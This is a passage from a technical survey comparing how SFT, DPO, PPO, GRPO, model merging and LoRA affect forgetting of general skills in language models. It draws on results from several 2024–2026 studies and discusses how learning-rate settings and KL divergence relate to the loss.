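Shenfeld and colleagues compared possible predictors of forgetting in a small image classifier. They trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Total size of the weight changes | 0.34 |
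| Weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Strength of the strongest pattern in the weight changes | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal signals | 0.52 to 0.55 |

These measures are somewhat predictive, but much less so than KL divergence on the new task, which scored 0.96. At 32-bit precision, every method produced dense, full-rank updates, so sparsity and rank did not distinguish the methods and have no scores.

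None of these studies shows that sparsity, rank or the avoidance of principal weights predicts how much skill a model will lose. In the distillation experiments, sparser runs forgot less, but a lower learning rate could explain both the sparsity and the reduced forgetting. The evidence on circuits comes from one model and one new task, where reinforcement learning kept more skill than SFT despite a larger KL divergence.

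Effective rank, a measure of how evenly the strength of a model's weights is spread across patterns, can stay almost the same even when the model gets much worse at a task. In an experiment by Altaf, random changes as large as those from real post-training barely altered the effective rank, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 60 to 5 per cent.

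## What direct comparisons of the methods show

Changes inside a model don't reliably show how much skill it has lost, so researchers also train similar models with different methods and test them. The main difficulty is keeping the comparison fair, because each method uses its own kind of data and settings, and the model may learn a different amount from each.

### PPO against DPO on the same preference pairs

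Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran an early controlled comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same pairs. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. The table shows each method's average scores over the five datasets.

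| Skill | Before | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 |

Neither DPO nor PPO damaged the models' knowledge. They differed most clearly in how well coding skill survived: PPO ended above the starting model on all five datasets, while DPO fell below it on three, by 6.1 points on one of them. PPO also did better at reasoning, perhaps because its models were far more likely to write out their working before answering. If so, PPO changed how the models use their reasoning skill rather than the skill itself.

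PPO's average lead in safety came entirely from one dataset, made of votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes cut the safety score to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other on average.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. PPO's overall average was 0.7 points higher than DPO's, but DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. With the best dataset, UltraFeedback, both methods improved reasoning and coding. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one then raised PPO's score on school mathematics from 53 to 58 per cent, but raised its overall average by only 0.6 points.

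The two methods had equal data, but PPO used more computing. The result is also old and comes from a single 13-billion-parameter model of the Llama 2 generation, so PPO's advantage in coding may not hold for newer models or better-tuned DPO.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO, DPO and two relatives of DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO combines SFT with a preference term and has no reference model. All four methods started from the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B and used the same mix of about 9,700 general and 10,800 safety examples.

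A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed for accuracy and for conciseness, and the percentage of harmful requests that the tested model answered. Each cell covers two test sets that differ from the training data. For accuracy and conciseness, the second set contains harder instructions.

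| Method | Accurate | Concise | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.0 / 75.8 | 53.4 / 56.5 | 57.9 / 91.4 |
| PPO | 58.9 / 74.5 | 58.4 / 58.7 | 18.0 / 0.4 |
| DPO | 63.4 / 82.7 | 31.7 / 31.1 | 12.6 / 2.6 |
| KTO | 65.8 / 83.9 | 37.8 / 44.0 | 31.2 / 37.1 |
| ORPO | 64.2 / 77.1 | 53.0 / 57.4 | 39.0 / 50.1 |

The PPO and DPO models both learned to refuse most harmful requests, and at these settings neither refused more than about 2 per cent of ordinary instructions. The DPO model's answers were more accurate than the PPO model's but much longer. Accuracy and length may be connected, because the judge counted completeness as part of accuracy and a long answer is more likely to be complete.

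Some of these rankings are unreliable. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 98 per cent of safety verdicts but only 63 per cent of conciseness verdicts. The table implies that PPO had a conciseness failure rate of 42 per cent on the first test set, but elsewhere the paper gives 83 per cent, which would make PPO the least concise method. DPO's lead over KTO in safety also reversed on a second model, Qwen2, where DPO answered 42 per cent of the harmful requests in both sets and KTO answered 16 to 17 per cent. Janiak and colleagues did not run PPO on Qwen2.

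This comparison is better evidence about alignment than about how much general skill survives, because it includes no standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding. A method could have damaged a model's abilities in any of these areas without affecting the results.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO on a broad set of skills

Thede and colleagues tested a much wider range of skills with CapTrack, their test suite. They used three Qwen 3 models, two Llama 3 models and two Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, once on legal data and once on medical data. The SFT sets had 60,000 examples, half from the target domain and half general. The DPO sets had 126,000 preference pairs, about 40 per cent from the target domain.

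SFT caused by far the most forgetting in these experiments. To check whether the data explained this, Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size for SFT and DPO. Models trained with DPO lost 2.71 per cent on average, close to the 2.43 per cent in the main experiment, while those trained with SFT lost 12.66 per cent. The training examples still differed because the two methods require different kinds.

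The changes behind the average differ widely. The table shows some of the percentage changes after SFT on legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Covering the relevant points | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length and detail of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

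Multilingual test scores also fell sharply, by 29.4 per cent for Llama after SFT and by around 9 per cent even after DPO. On the group of tests covering knowledge, mathematics and code, Gemma lost 11.3 per cent and Llama 4.3 per cent, mostly in mathematics and code. Scores for keeping track of a conversation over several turns fell by 16.6 per cent for Llama and 10.2 per cent for Gemma. Larger models did not consistently forget less.

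The largest loss, 54.9 per cent for Gemma, was in willingness to respond to incomplete requests. The test removes the last 100 tokens of a long prompt, including the question, and counts a refusal as a loss. Some developers would prefer a model that refuses here, and some would welcome shorter and plainer answers. The gap between 12.66 and 2.71 per cent therefore overstates how much more skill SFT removed, although the losses in mathematics, code and other languages are harder to dismiss as matters of preference.

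DPO also lowered Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests by 7.1 per cent and Qwen's by 1.1 per cent. It lowered Qwen's score for using software tools by 5.3 per cent.

Running DPO after SFT recovered part of the performance lost during SFT. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent, and its coverage of relevant points went from 14.1 per cent below the original model to 4.8 per cent above it. Mathematics scores recovered partly, and coding scores less consistently. Thede and colleagues caution that a higher score may not mean the model has regained the skill. For example, a model that pads its answers could cover more points without understanding the question any better.

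### Did DPO forget less because it learned less?

Thede and colleagues tried to prevent this in the main experiment by choosing learning rates that would give SFT and DPO similar gains in law and medicine. They used 0.000001 for SFT and 0.0000002 for DPO. As a rough check, the table shows the median result of the seven models on four tests. The first three rows show the percentage change from the original model, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

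| Test | DPO | SFT | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | +3.2 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Classifying health advice | +3.1 | +3.6 | +6.1 |
| Recognising claims about cause and effect | +4.0 | +34.2 | +26.3 |
| Answering patients' questions | 79.2 | 30.4 | 84.5 |

In law, models gained more on legal reasoning from DPO than from SFT in five of seven cases, so DPO does not seem to have caused less forgetting because the models learned less. In medicine, which method produced the larger gain depends on the test. SFT gave every model a larger gain on claims about cause and effect, while DPO did far better on patients' questions, where the models had learned from its training pairs what a good answer looked like. Because the models learned different things from the two methods, there is no single level of learning at which to compare their forgetting.

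Low original scores also inflate some percentages, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama's 140 per cent gain on health advice after SFT. The matched comparison, which gave the 12.66 and 2.71 per cent figures, included no results in law or medicine, so it can't answer the question either.

The GRPO experiment is closer to RLHF because it used a reward model trained for the legal domain. Thede and colleagues ran it on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using about 41,000 legal examples. Average forgetting was about 4 per cent, similar to DPO's. Knowledge and default behaviour changed little, but Llama lost noticeably more on following instructions and keeping to an output format. The difference of 1 or 2 points between the methods does not show which is better, because the models, the data and the amount of training all differed from those in the DPO experiment, and the paper does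 not report GRPO's gains on legal tasks.

All seven models had already been through their developers' own post-training, so the experiments measure the effects of adapting a finished chat model rather than those of a first round of alignment on an SFT model. The narrow subject matter is less of a problem. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with the same amount of general data, some skills suffered less and others more, and neither dataset was consistently better.

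### Merging and LoRA in the same tests

The same team also merged trained models with the originals, using several of the formulas described earlier. The main tests used TIES on SFT models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the team also tried plain averaging and DARE. It merged two other trained versions of that model, each with the original. One had been trained with DPO and the other with SFT followed by DPO.

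In every merge, a larger share of the trained model relative to the original improved legal performance but increased forgetting. The merging formula changed the shape of this trade-off but never removed it. Applying DPO to a merged model recovered some of the lost legal performance while keeping part of the benefit of merging.

LoRA behaved similarly. Models with larger adapters learned more law and forgot more, and so did models trained at higher learning rates. The team varied the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001.

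Thede and colleagues conclude that merging and LoRA reduce forgetting only by giving up gains from training. This is weaker evidence against merging than it sounds, because they did not compare merged models with less heavily trained ones at equal legal performance. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that merging did better.

### Merging against preference training

A merge can also bring alignment into a model that lacks it. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, tested this on two versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained on medicine and finance. These specialist models often gave harmful answers. The team's method, MergeAlign, starts from the pre-trained model and adds two sets of changes at full strength:

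merged = pre-trained + (specialist − pre-trained) + (chat − pre-trained)

The chat model was Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. If a parameter is 0.20 in the pre-trained model, 0.23 in the specialist and 0.19 in the chat model, its merged value is 0.20 + 0.03 − 0.01, or 0.22. This formula adds both sets of changes in full, whereas an average would shrink them. Scaling down the two sets gave worse results.

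The table compares the merge with DPO and ORPO applied to the specialist models. Skill is the average score on five tests in each subject, and safety is the percentage of answers that a safety classifier accepted on one set of 3,021 prompts.

| Model | Medical skill | Safety | Financial skill | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Specialist after DPO | 59.5 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
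| Specialist after ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 83.7 |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 96.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 99.7 |
| Chat model | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 99.3 |

The merged models were as safe as the chat model and nearly as skilled as the specialists. Some individual scores changed more than the averages did. The financial merge lost 7 points on questions about company reports and gained 9 on judging the tone of financial news.

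The comparison was uneven because the merge inherited all of Meta's post-training, while DPO and ORPO trained only LoRA adapters on 7,000 preference pairs. The DPO run clearly went wrong, since it made the finance model less safe. When Thakkar and colleagues trained all the parameters of the medical model with ORPO, safety rose from 81.5 to 89.6 per cent, though medical skill fell by another point. Better preference data also helped a little. A stronger DPO run might have closed much of the gap with merging.

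If a well-aligned chat model with the same ancestor as a specialist model already exists, merging the two can be better than a small preference-training run, and the merge itself took only three or four minutes. This does not work for every specialist. With Qwen 2.5 models, merging made a coding specialist safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a mathematics specialist less safe and worse at mathematics.

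Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) compare DPO and merging more evenly in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*. They taught five Qwen 3 models Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal, through SFT on 446,000 examples. They then tried three ways to restore the models' other skills. DPO used about 234,000 preference pairs, 98 per cent in English and none in Wolof. A two-way merge weighted the SFT model at 60 per cent and the original at 40 per cent, and a three-way merge gave equal weight to the original, the SFT model and the DPO model.

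The table shows the overall score on 63 tasks in Wolof, French and English, where 0 is the score for random answering and 1 is the maximum.

| Parameters | Original | SFT | SFT and DPO | Two-way merge | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −1.53 | −1.52 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 | −1.68 |
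| 0.6 billion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | −2.24 |

Merging was clearly better than DPO for the largest model. SFT had cut its instruction-following score from 0.67 to 0.41. The two-way merge brought it back up to 0.57, and DPO to 0.47. The merge also raised the score for understanding Wolof from 0.29 to 0.36, even though the original model scored only 0.10. Like the merges by Hu and colleagues that beat both parents, this one did more than trade one skill for another. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO and merging were level overall, but merging restored more of the ability to call software functions. SFT had cut that score from 0.67 to 0.35. The merge raised it to 0.50, while DPO left it unchanged.

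Merging failed for the 4-billion-parameter model. The merged model scored −7.74 for writing Wolof and could no longer produce usable text, but it kept much of what the original knew. Its knowledge score fell from 0.32 to 0.26 and its reasoning score from 0.39 to 0.32. Lecorvé and colleagues relate the failures to small model size, but the two-way merges of the two smallest models did not collapse, so size can't be the whole explanation. They also suggest that the settings, which they had tuned for the 8-billion-parameter model, may not have suited the others.

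DPO had an advantage here because its training pairs covered instruction following, coding, mathematics and safety, so the models could relearn those skills from new examples. Merging used no new data, which makes the result for the 14-billion-parameter model more impressive. However, the damage came from teaching a new language with SFT, not from alignment. The study included no reinforcement learning and no comparison with a shorter SFT run, and all the models came from one family.

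### No equal test of all three

None of these five studies compares RLHF, DPO and merging under equal conditions. Thede and colleagues come closest because they ran the same tests on DPO, GRPO and merged models, but they used different data for GRPO and never merged the models it produced. Lin and colleagues merged models aligned with PPO and with DPO to study merging, not to rank the two alignment methods.

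A fair test would train one SFT model with RLHF and, separately, with DPO, using the same preference pairs, then merge each trained model with the original SFT model at several coefficients. It would then compare general skills between models whose answers people liked equally well.

| Study | Methods and models | Main result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO and DPO, 13 billion parameters | Coding rose 1.3 points with PPO and fell 1.6 with DPO; knowledge was unchanged | Old model; PPO used more computing |
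| Janiak and colleagues | PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, 7 billion | PPO and DPO answered the fewest harmful requests; DPO was wordier | No tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding |
| Thede and colleagues, matched test | SFT and DPO | SFT lost 12.66% and DPO 2.71% | Already aligned models; no measure of what each method gained |
| Thede and colleagues, GRPO test | GRPO, 8 to 14 billion | Lost about 4% | Different data; no measure of gains |
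| Thede and colleagues, merging test | Merges after SFT and DPO, 8 to 14 billion | Less forgetting, but smaller legal gains | No comparison with shorter training |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Merging, DPO and ORPO, 8 billion | The merge was 99.7% safe and kept nearly all specialist skill | Weak DPO run against Meta's finished chat model |
| Lecorvé and colleagues | DPO and merging after the same SFT, 0.6 to 14 billion | Merging won at 14 billion, tied at 8 billion and collapsed at 4 billion | No reinforcement learning; one model family; only DPO had new data |

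## Whether the method or its settings decides the loss

When one method preserves more skill than another, the cause may be the method itself or the settings researchers chose for it, such as learning rate and batch size. Two studies from 2025 argue that on-policy training protects old skills, but several from 2026 found that much of this advantage disappears when SFT uses better settings. Most of the evidence compares SFT with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, or with self-distillation, in which a model learns from another copy of itself, so it applies only indirectly to DPO and RLHF.

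### The case for on-policy training

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They trained some with SFT and others with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty for GRPO. They varied the settings of both methods and compared the resulting Pareto fronts. GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss on six tests of other skills. With SFT, the loss grew as the new skill improved, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a large loss.

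Forgetting correlated with the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In the small image classifier described earlier, a single curve fitted to this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the model. In the language models it explained 71 per cent. These figures use KL(start ‖ trained). RLHF's penalty uses the reverse, KL(trained ‖ start), which explained 93 per cent in the classifier.

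On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small because it trains the model on answers it already gives. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 30 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C 60 per cent, and both A and B are correct. If training removes C and keeps the other two in proportion, the model gives A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent, and KL(trained ‖ start) is 0.92. If SFT uses demonstrations that always say B, the model learns to give B every time, and the divergence is 2.30, even though both trained models are always right. Under simplifying assumptions that real networks do not fully meet, reinforcement learning provably converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting one.

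Training on fixed answers can preserve old skills as well as reinforcement learning does if the answers are close to what the model would have written. For the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the model least. SFT on those labels preserved more old skill than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers written by a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that method's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills.

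### The SimPO test

In GRPO, unlike in SFT, the model learns from its own answers, and it also learns from bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to find out which of these differences mattered.

| Source of answers | Good answers only | Good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed data | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce, which trains the model only on its own correct answers, behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with much less divergence, so learning from bad answers did not explain GRPO's advantage.

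This test is the closest of the experiments to a comparison with DPO, because SimPO also trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. The loss was

loss = −ln σ( ln p(chosen) − ln p(rejected) − 1 )

It has no reference model, so it doesn't tie the trained model to its starting point the way DPO's loss partly does. The pairs also came from outside the model, with the SFT demonstrations as the chosen answers and another model's answers as the rejected ones.

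The learning rates are a bigger problem for anyone applying the result to DPO. The SimPO runs used rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009. Kim and colleagues used 0.000005 in their DPO experiments and Thede and colleagues used 0.0000002, so even the lowest SimPO rate was twice the first and 50 times the second. DPO at its usual settings might change a model much less.

### Two directions of KL

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers used for SFT. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on the other tests, in points. A negative loss is an improvement.

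| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

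Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, without GRPO's group average, learned less but also mostly kept their old skills.

SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), where the target is the ideal model for the task. RLHF's objective amounts to minimising the reverse, KL(model ‖ target). The invented example below shows how the two directions differ. Its target gives two answers equally often and almost never gives a third.

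| | A | B | C | KL(target ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Model that spreads out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Model that picks one answer | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

SFT's direction of KL divergence heavily penalises a model for missing answers that the target gives, so it favours models that spread probability across many answers. Reinforcement learning uses the opposite direction, which heavily penalises giving answers that the target avoids and so favours models that settle on one answer. Reinforcement learning might therefore seem more likely to make a model lose old skills.

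Chen and colleagues explain why it often doesn't, using a simulation in which probability curves stand in for models. The target curve has two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A model with a single hump has to stretch or move it to reach the new task. By the time this model had nearly learned the task, its overlap with the old hump had fallen by 0.64 under SFT-style training and by 0.70 under RL-style training, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that starts with two humps can move one and leave the other in place. RL-style training did this with almost no loss, while SFT-style training took probability from the old hump and reduced the overlap by 0.12. A real language model has many separate skills, so it is probably more like the model with two humps.

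The simulation does not settle whether the method or its settings caused the forgetting. The SFT-style run that showed forgetting used a learning rate 15 times that of the run it was compared with. At the lower rate, SFT-style training failed to learn the new task. Reinforcement learning's direction also caused forgetting when the new task was far enough from what the model could already do.

Sampling at every step may not be necessary. When the Qwen models wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones with SFT, they matched ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. Sampling answers only once, from the starting model, was not enough.

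### The case for better settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of SFT's forgetting comes from settings chosen only to improve the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools with two sets of SFT settings, one with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64, and a gentler one with a rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16. With the gentler settings, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more on average across six older skills. Its instruction-following score fell from 73.3 to 69.9 per cent with the gentler settings and to 40.1 with the other set.

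They also repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments, changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tests, in points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
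| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

With the larger model, SFT matched GRPO on the knowledge task with essentially no loss of other skills. On the instruction task, it preserved other skills as well as GRPO did but learned about 3 points less. With the smaller model, the new settings closed 82 to 89 per cent of the gap in retention, and GRPO stayed ahead by 3 or 4 points. Settings therefore explain most of the large losses in these four experiments, but perhaps not all of the difference between the methods.

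The original SFT learning rates were much higher than GRPO's. Joshi and colleagues took SFT rates of 0.00005 and 0.0001 from the published training script, which are 10 and 20 times the rate they used for GRPO. The original paper lists 0.000005 for the larger models without distinguishing between SFT and GRPO, but reruns at the script's rates reproduced the heavy forgetting.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well, even after ten passes over the data. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, from 128 to 16 in most cases, which gives the model eight times as many small updates per pass. This may partly explain why their models learned more. Training on the starting model's own answers may also limit how much SFT can teach.

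Piskorz and colleagues ran distillation experiments to isolate the effect of who writes the answers. The main experiments paired 1-billion-parameter Llama students with 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, and varied the learning rate and the direction of KL. The average score on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. Who wrote the answers made much less difference, and in a wider sweep of learning rates on arithmetic, teacher-written answers usually caused slightly less forgetting.

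With SFT's KL direction, the lower rate also taught the new tasks about as well as the higher one, so the students did not keep their skills simply by learning less. On-policy answers also raised accuracy on harder arithmetic problems by 10 to 15 per cent. When the teacher reasoned in Spanish, students trained on their own answers with reinforcement learning's KL direction mostly kept replying in English, while the other students switched almost completely to Spanish.

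The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned from a teacher's probabilities rather than from rewards. Their teachers came from the same model family, which may have made the teachers' answers more familiar to them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from Qwen3-32B for SFT and found much wider forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The source of the answers could therefore matter more when the teacher and student are less alike.

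### What KL divergence can predict

On-policy answers and a low learning rate can each keep KL divergence small, so the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not settle whether the method or its settings determines the loss. Joshi and colleagues did not report the KL divergence of their models, so it is unclear whether their gentler settings worked by keeping the divergence small.

The divergence also predicted forgetting less well in other experiments. Across the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues studied, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so it accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation. After SFT on its own correct answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14 points with a divergence of 3 on the knowledge task, but only 3 points with a divergence of 25 on the instruction task. This may be partly because the divergence adds up over all the tokens of an answer, so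 tasks with long answers tend to have higher values. The researchers also estimated it from only 100 examples.

A more basic problem is that the new task's prompts may have little in common with prompts that use the old skills. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence measured on an old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. Keeping divergence low on the new task protects the old one only if the two tasks are similar enough.

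Even so, the KL divergence on the new task could be a useful early warning of heavy forgetting. Joshi and colleagues looked for signs that would not require testing the old skills, but neither the size of the parameter changes nor the training loss separated the good runs from the bad ones. They did not try KL divergence, which needs only the two models and prompts from the new task.

Training loss doesn't reveal how much general skill a model has lost, perhaps partly because the learning rate affects more than how much the model learns. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that large and small learning rates produce qualitatively different models even when SFT reaches the same loss.

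### Choosing settings that preserve old skills

Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing among trained models. The first picks the model with the highest value of

score = change on the new task + average change on old skills

The alternative is to set a limit on the average loss, such as 2 points, and choose the model with the largest gain among those within the limit.

The rules were written for SFT but could apply to any method. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer runs DPO at four learning rates. Alignment gain is the rise in how often people prefer the model's answers, and both changes are in points.

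| Learning rate | Alignment gain | Loss of general skill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000002 | 8 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.000001 | 14 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.000005 | 18 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| 0.00001 | 19 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

A developer who looked only at alignment would choose 0.00001 and lose 9 points of skill. The best setting by the score is 0.000005, which gives up 1 point of alignment and keeps 5.5 more points of skill. A developer who could lose no more than 2 points of skill would choose 0.000001.

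The score gives equal weight to a point of alignment and a point of general skill, but developers should choose these weights deliberately. If a lost point of skill counts double, the setting 0.000001 scores best, at 12. Averages can also hide large losses in individual skills. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on bar exam questions, the SFT settings with the best score lost 9.9 points on average, but about 19 in mathematics and 23 in instruction following. A separate limit on the loss in each important skill would have ruled out that model.

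A lower learning rate does not always preserve more skill, so the developer has to test different rates. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.2 per cent on instruction following before training. After one pass of SFT, it scored 54.3 per cent at a learning rate of 0.00005 but only 40.5 per cent at 0.00001. The model also learned less competition mathematics at the lower rate.

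### Whether the comparisons are fair

Tuning SFT to preserve old skills is fair if the other method is tuned for that too. The four repeated experiments used new settings for SFT but only one setting per task for GRPO, so better settings might have improved GRPO as well.

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the settings of both methods and compared the models that retained the most at each level of new skill. Their SFT settings included a learning rate of 0.00001 with batches of 16, which also worked well for Joshi and colleagues on tool use. SFT still preserved less skill than GRPO. The criticism about settings therefore applies much more strongly to the results of Chen and colleagues. The two teams used models of different sizes, and Joshi and colleagues did not train on mathematics, where the earlier gap was largest.

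Joshi and colleagues compared SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) more evenly. In SDFT, the model generates an answer and learns to match, at each token, the next-token probabilities of a second copy that is given a correct demonstration. The table shows the largest gain each method achieved within a limit on average forgetting, in points.

| New task | SFT, limit 2 | SDFT, limit 2 | SFT, limit 3 | SDFT, limit 3 |
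|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

SFT kept up with SDFT on science and tool use. On the bar exam, allowing one more point of forgetting let SDFT learn far more but did not help SFT. SDFT also had twice as many combinations of settings to choose from, because the researchers tried two rates for updating the second copy of the model.

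SDFT was less sensitive to poor settings than SFT. As the learning rate rose, forgetting went from mild to severe over a wider range, and the worst losses were usually smaller. This supports the idea that on-policy training gives the developer more room for error. Tuning is still necessary, because choosing SDFT settings only for the new task could lower old skills by several points.

Room for error matters because many developers do not tune their settings to preserve general skills. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested 19 models after SFT, 16 of them popular public ones, and found an average loss of 33.2 points in general skills. Without the results of three nutrition models on two of the tests, the average loss is still 23.7 points.

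*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on programming problems and tested it on instruction following, chat and knowledge. On-policy self-distillation also did best here, with a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO. SFT on correct answers that the model generated as its own teacher did much worse on the programming problems and caused more forgetting.

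### The cost of tuning for retention

A full search of the settings can take many runs. Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT and tested each on nine groups of skills. They then looked for a procedure that needs fewer runs. It starts with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range. If the average loss exceeds 2 points, the developer tries a lower rate. Otherwise, the developer tries a higher one. After about three runs, the developer tries the best rate with a larger batch and continues only if the score improves.

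This procedure would have needed four runs instead of 21. It found the best settings for science and tool use but missed the best score on the bar exam by 2.7 points. The researchers applied it to results they already had, so a new model or task may need more runs.

They also reduced the amount of testing. Most skills rose and fell together, and three tests (knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choices as all nine groups. But they picked these three after seeing which combinations worked on science. A developer should still run the full set on the final model, particularly the tests that require written answers, because at the highest learning rate scores on those fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 for multiple-choice tests.

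### What the results mean for RLHF and DPO

None of these comparisons trained a model on human preferences. The evidence that on-policy training keeps a model close to its starting point is relevant to RLHF, but it doesn't guarantee that RLHF preserves general skill. InstructGPT also learned from its own answers, with a KL penalty, and still got worse at reading and translation.

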